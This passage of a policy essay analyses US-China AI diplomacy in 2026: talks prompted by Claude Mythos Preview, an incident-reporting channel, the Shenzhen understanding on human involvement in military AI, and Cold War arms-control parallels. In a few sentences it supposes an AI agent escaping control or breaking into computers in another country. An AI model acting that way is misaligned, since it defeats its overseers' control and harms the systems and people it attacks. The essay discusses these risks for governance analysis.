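Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but says the team did not seem particularly interested. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview changed that in spring 2026. Its ability to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, the Los Angeles Times reported, and before Trump's visit to Beijing in May the White House said it wanted a channel of communication on AI. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that American policymakers still gave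 almost no support to formal talks on governing AI because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China announced the talks as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, as Asia Society noted. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

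The talks took place in September under Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who also led the trade negotiations. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, but China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of trade consultations. Combining AI and trade gives negotiators more to offer each other. But it also ties AI to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new tariff dispute could end talks on both.

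Chinese suspicion of American motives also persisted. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI.

When Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments published what they had agreed. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) includes both items and adds that the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

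The two governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The wording would matter in a treaty, because MIRI's draft would ban superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability, while Trump uses the word for all AI.

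Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

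A government whose AI agent has escaped has good reason to report it quickly, before the other side mistakes the accident for an attack. But a government that has launched an attack will not admit it, and may call it an accident. The reporting channel can therefore prevent a misunderstanding only if the other side believes the message, which would be easier if both governments had already exchanged evidence about smaller incidents.

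In November Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could be useful, since any pact to keep dangerous models from others would need agreed tests.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

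The Chinese account is more general. In People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Xi had said much the same at the White House in September. The declaration the two leaders issued with Vladimir Putin on the day of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the understanding Bessent described.

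Beijing could easily disown a promise that only Washington has described. China's silence does not prove Bessent wrong, though, since governments often leave things out of their summaries.

Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing its target. He then said no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A general could satisfy the second version by approving an offensive and leaving every strike in it to software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

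| Meeting | What the two sides promised | Who described it | What remains undefined | Check or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold talks on AI risks | Both | The agenda | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both | AI's part in warnings and advice | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI | Mainly Beijing | The agenda and who would take part | None |
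| Washington, September 2026 | Another exchange by November, and an incident channel | Both | Which incidents to report | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent | "Major" military action, and "involved" | None |

The only figure in any of these promises is the date of the next meeting.

### What each government wants

Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA reported that he called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it carefully. After the September summit he had said the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent, who did more than anyone else in Washington to create the dialogue, argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the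 best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Some former officials are also wary of how Beijing negotiates. The Los Angeles Times reports that China said it lagged behind the United States when it joined the World Trade Organization, and again in cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Washington now believes the resulting agreements put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler therefore wants any AI talks to start from American interests.

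Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The United States restricts chip exports to China, so this was partly a request for chips. In his published remarks in Washington and Shenzhen, Xi called for human control of AI and for preventing misuse, but did not mention slowing development or capping computing power.

Beijing has said since 2023 that the United Nations should lead on governing AI. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, under a General Assembly resolution described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Asia Times reported that China also announced AI partnerships that month with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. A UN forum suits Beijing because many UN members want access to AI more than they want limits on it.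 Such a forum also has a better claim to represent the countries that a bargain between two powers would leave out. But negotiating a cap on training runs there would be slow, and Trump has already rejected anything resembling global regulation.

Trump and Xi are closer on limits than the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) implies. Both want humans to stay in control of AI, and both expect their own companies to keep building more capable models. SALT I became possible when each superpower wanted to cap part of the other's arsenal and would accept a cap on its own in return. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly named such a trade for AI.

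### Whether they could keep a promise

Unlike the missiles that SALT I counted, which governments owned, most frontier models belong to private companies. An American president who agreed to cap training runs would need legal authority over those companies, and Asia Society finds that no American agency clearly has it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has most of the government's expertise in testing models but cannot stop a release. Its new director lost the job after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing their most capable models, but they are free to refuse.

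China has a similar problem. Several ministries, the security services and the armed forces have a say, and none is clearly in charge of judging how dangerous a model is. Asia Society's argument explains why talks can stall even when both leaders want them to succeed. It does less to explain why neither leader has proposed a limit, since both could strengthen their agencies if they thought it urgent.

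Congress could supply the missing authority. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party made gains in that month's midterm elections, but one member's appeal is weak evidence of what Congress would pass, and Trump could veto any bill.

Governments have more direct control over their own armed forces, and both the United States and China are speeding up their military adoption of AI. In June Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping the systems controllable and lines of accountability clear, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide and act before its enemies do. He warned that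 without a clear list of decisions reserved for humans, commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

A dispute in Washington shows how hard such a list might be to write. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused a contract allowing "any lawful use" of its models, according to Fudan University. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later blocked the label. The Pentagon's objection to a supplier writing the rules is compatible with wanting humans in charge. But a government that fought a domestic supplier's restrictions would probably also resist precise wording in a treaty.

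Asia Society sees better prospects for agreement on models that could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. China's safety framework lists these dangers, and neither China nor the United States wants third parties to get such help. US nuclear laboratories also have relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Even here, Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce technical exchanges and modest confidence-building measures rather than a treaty. An agreement on these models would also mainly restrict their distribution to others rather than limit the two states themselves.

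### The wider record on military AI

Other countries have tried to set rules for military AI through the UN and a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The REAIM declarations are not binding, so a state gives up little by signing one. The UN General Assembly has mostly asked for reports and more talks in its resolutions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

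| Event | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly committee, November 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

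The 2023 resolution passed by 152 votes to 4 and the 2025 one by 156 to 5, so the great powers have resisted something that most governments want. The American position also changed with the president. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, compared with about 60 in Seoul.

China refused to endorse the Seoul text two months before it reached the Lima understanding with Washington. The Seoul text called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear weapons, while the Lima understanding covered only the decision to use them. Beijing may also have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, which gave it a summit in return.

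The most natural forum for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments have formally discussed the subject since 2017. Its members decide by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia can each block a text. Disagreement over definitions has been as large an obstacle as the consensus rule. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, cannot be switched off after launch, which few armed forces would want. Pentagon policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and leaves officials to decide what is appropriate.

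Both governments could therefore accept the Shenzhen understanding without changing any weapons. That makes it more plausible that Xi agreed to it, but it also weakens the case for calling it a limit.

### Nine years from the hotline to SALT I

The incident channel is comparable to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline carried typed messages because the two governments thought speech was too easy to misunderstand. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the war.

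In September 1971 the superpowers agreed to report certain events to each other, including accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, and planned missile launches in the other's direction. They signed SALT I the following May, nearly nine years after the hotline agreement.

Some evidence supports the view that the present steps are the start of such a path. In Geneva the Chinese delegation would hardly discuss losing control of AI, but two years later Xi raised the subject himself. The two governments agreed on the incident channel about five months after Mythos appeared, faster than Kennedy and Khrushchev reached agreement after the Cuban missile crisis. Modest steps can also prepare for larger ones. For example, an agency that collected companies' accident reports for the channel could later monitor a limit. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown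 University told VOA that the most realistic goal for now is for each country to explain which risks it sees.

The Cold War sequence is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The hotline came before SALT I but did not produce it, and better satellites and rough parity explain much more of why the agreement was reached. Washington and Beijing have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, and neither has led to a limit on any weapon. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. The Cold War hotline also did not stop the arms race, since the Soviet Union overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles after the line opened and before SALT I was signed.

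Nine years would be a very long time in AI. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a rule based on today's large training runs would by then have to cover runs about 1/20,000 the size to include equally capable models.

Sceptics can go further and call the present steps a substitute for limits. The partial test ban of 1963 moved nuclear tests underground, where they continued for decades, and public pressure for a complete ban faded. Leaders who can point to a dialogue on superintelligence may likewise find it easier to avoid a law or a treaty. Washington issued a chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that the dialogue has not eased the competition much.

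We can judge between these readings by asking how likely a government would be to take each step if it never intended to limit itself. Suppose an American official thinks there is an even chance that Beijing would accept real limits. If a willing government would agree to an incident channel 95 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 80 per cent, Beijing's agreement should raise the official's estimate only to about 54 per cent. Suppose instead that Beijing let foreign inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres. If a willing government would do this 60 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 5 per cent, the estimate should rise to about 92 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method, which a Chinese official could also apply to Washington.

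By this standard, the record so far is little evidence of whether either country would accept limits. The sceptics are right about what the two governments have agreed, though that doesn't rule out a larger bargain later. A list of reportable incidents, like the one of 1971, would be a modest improvement and need no new technology. It would be a stronger sign if one government used the channel to report a serious failure by one of its own leading companies before the other government found out. Doing so would cause it some embarrassment and might reveal something about what the company's models can do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where, AsiaOne reported, they would probably have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
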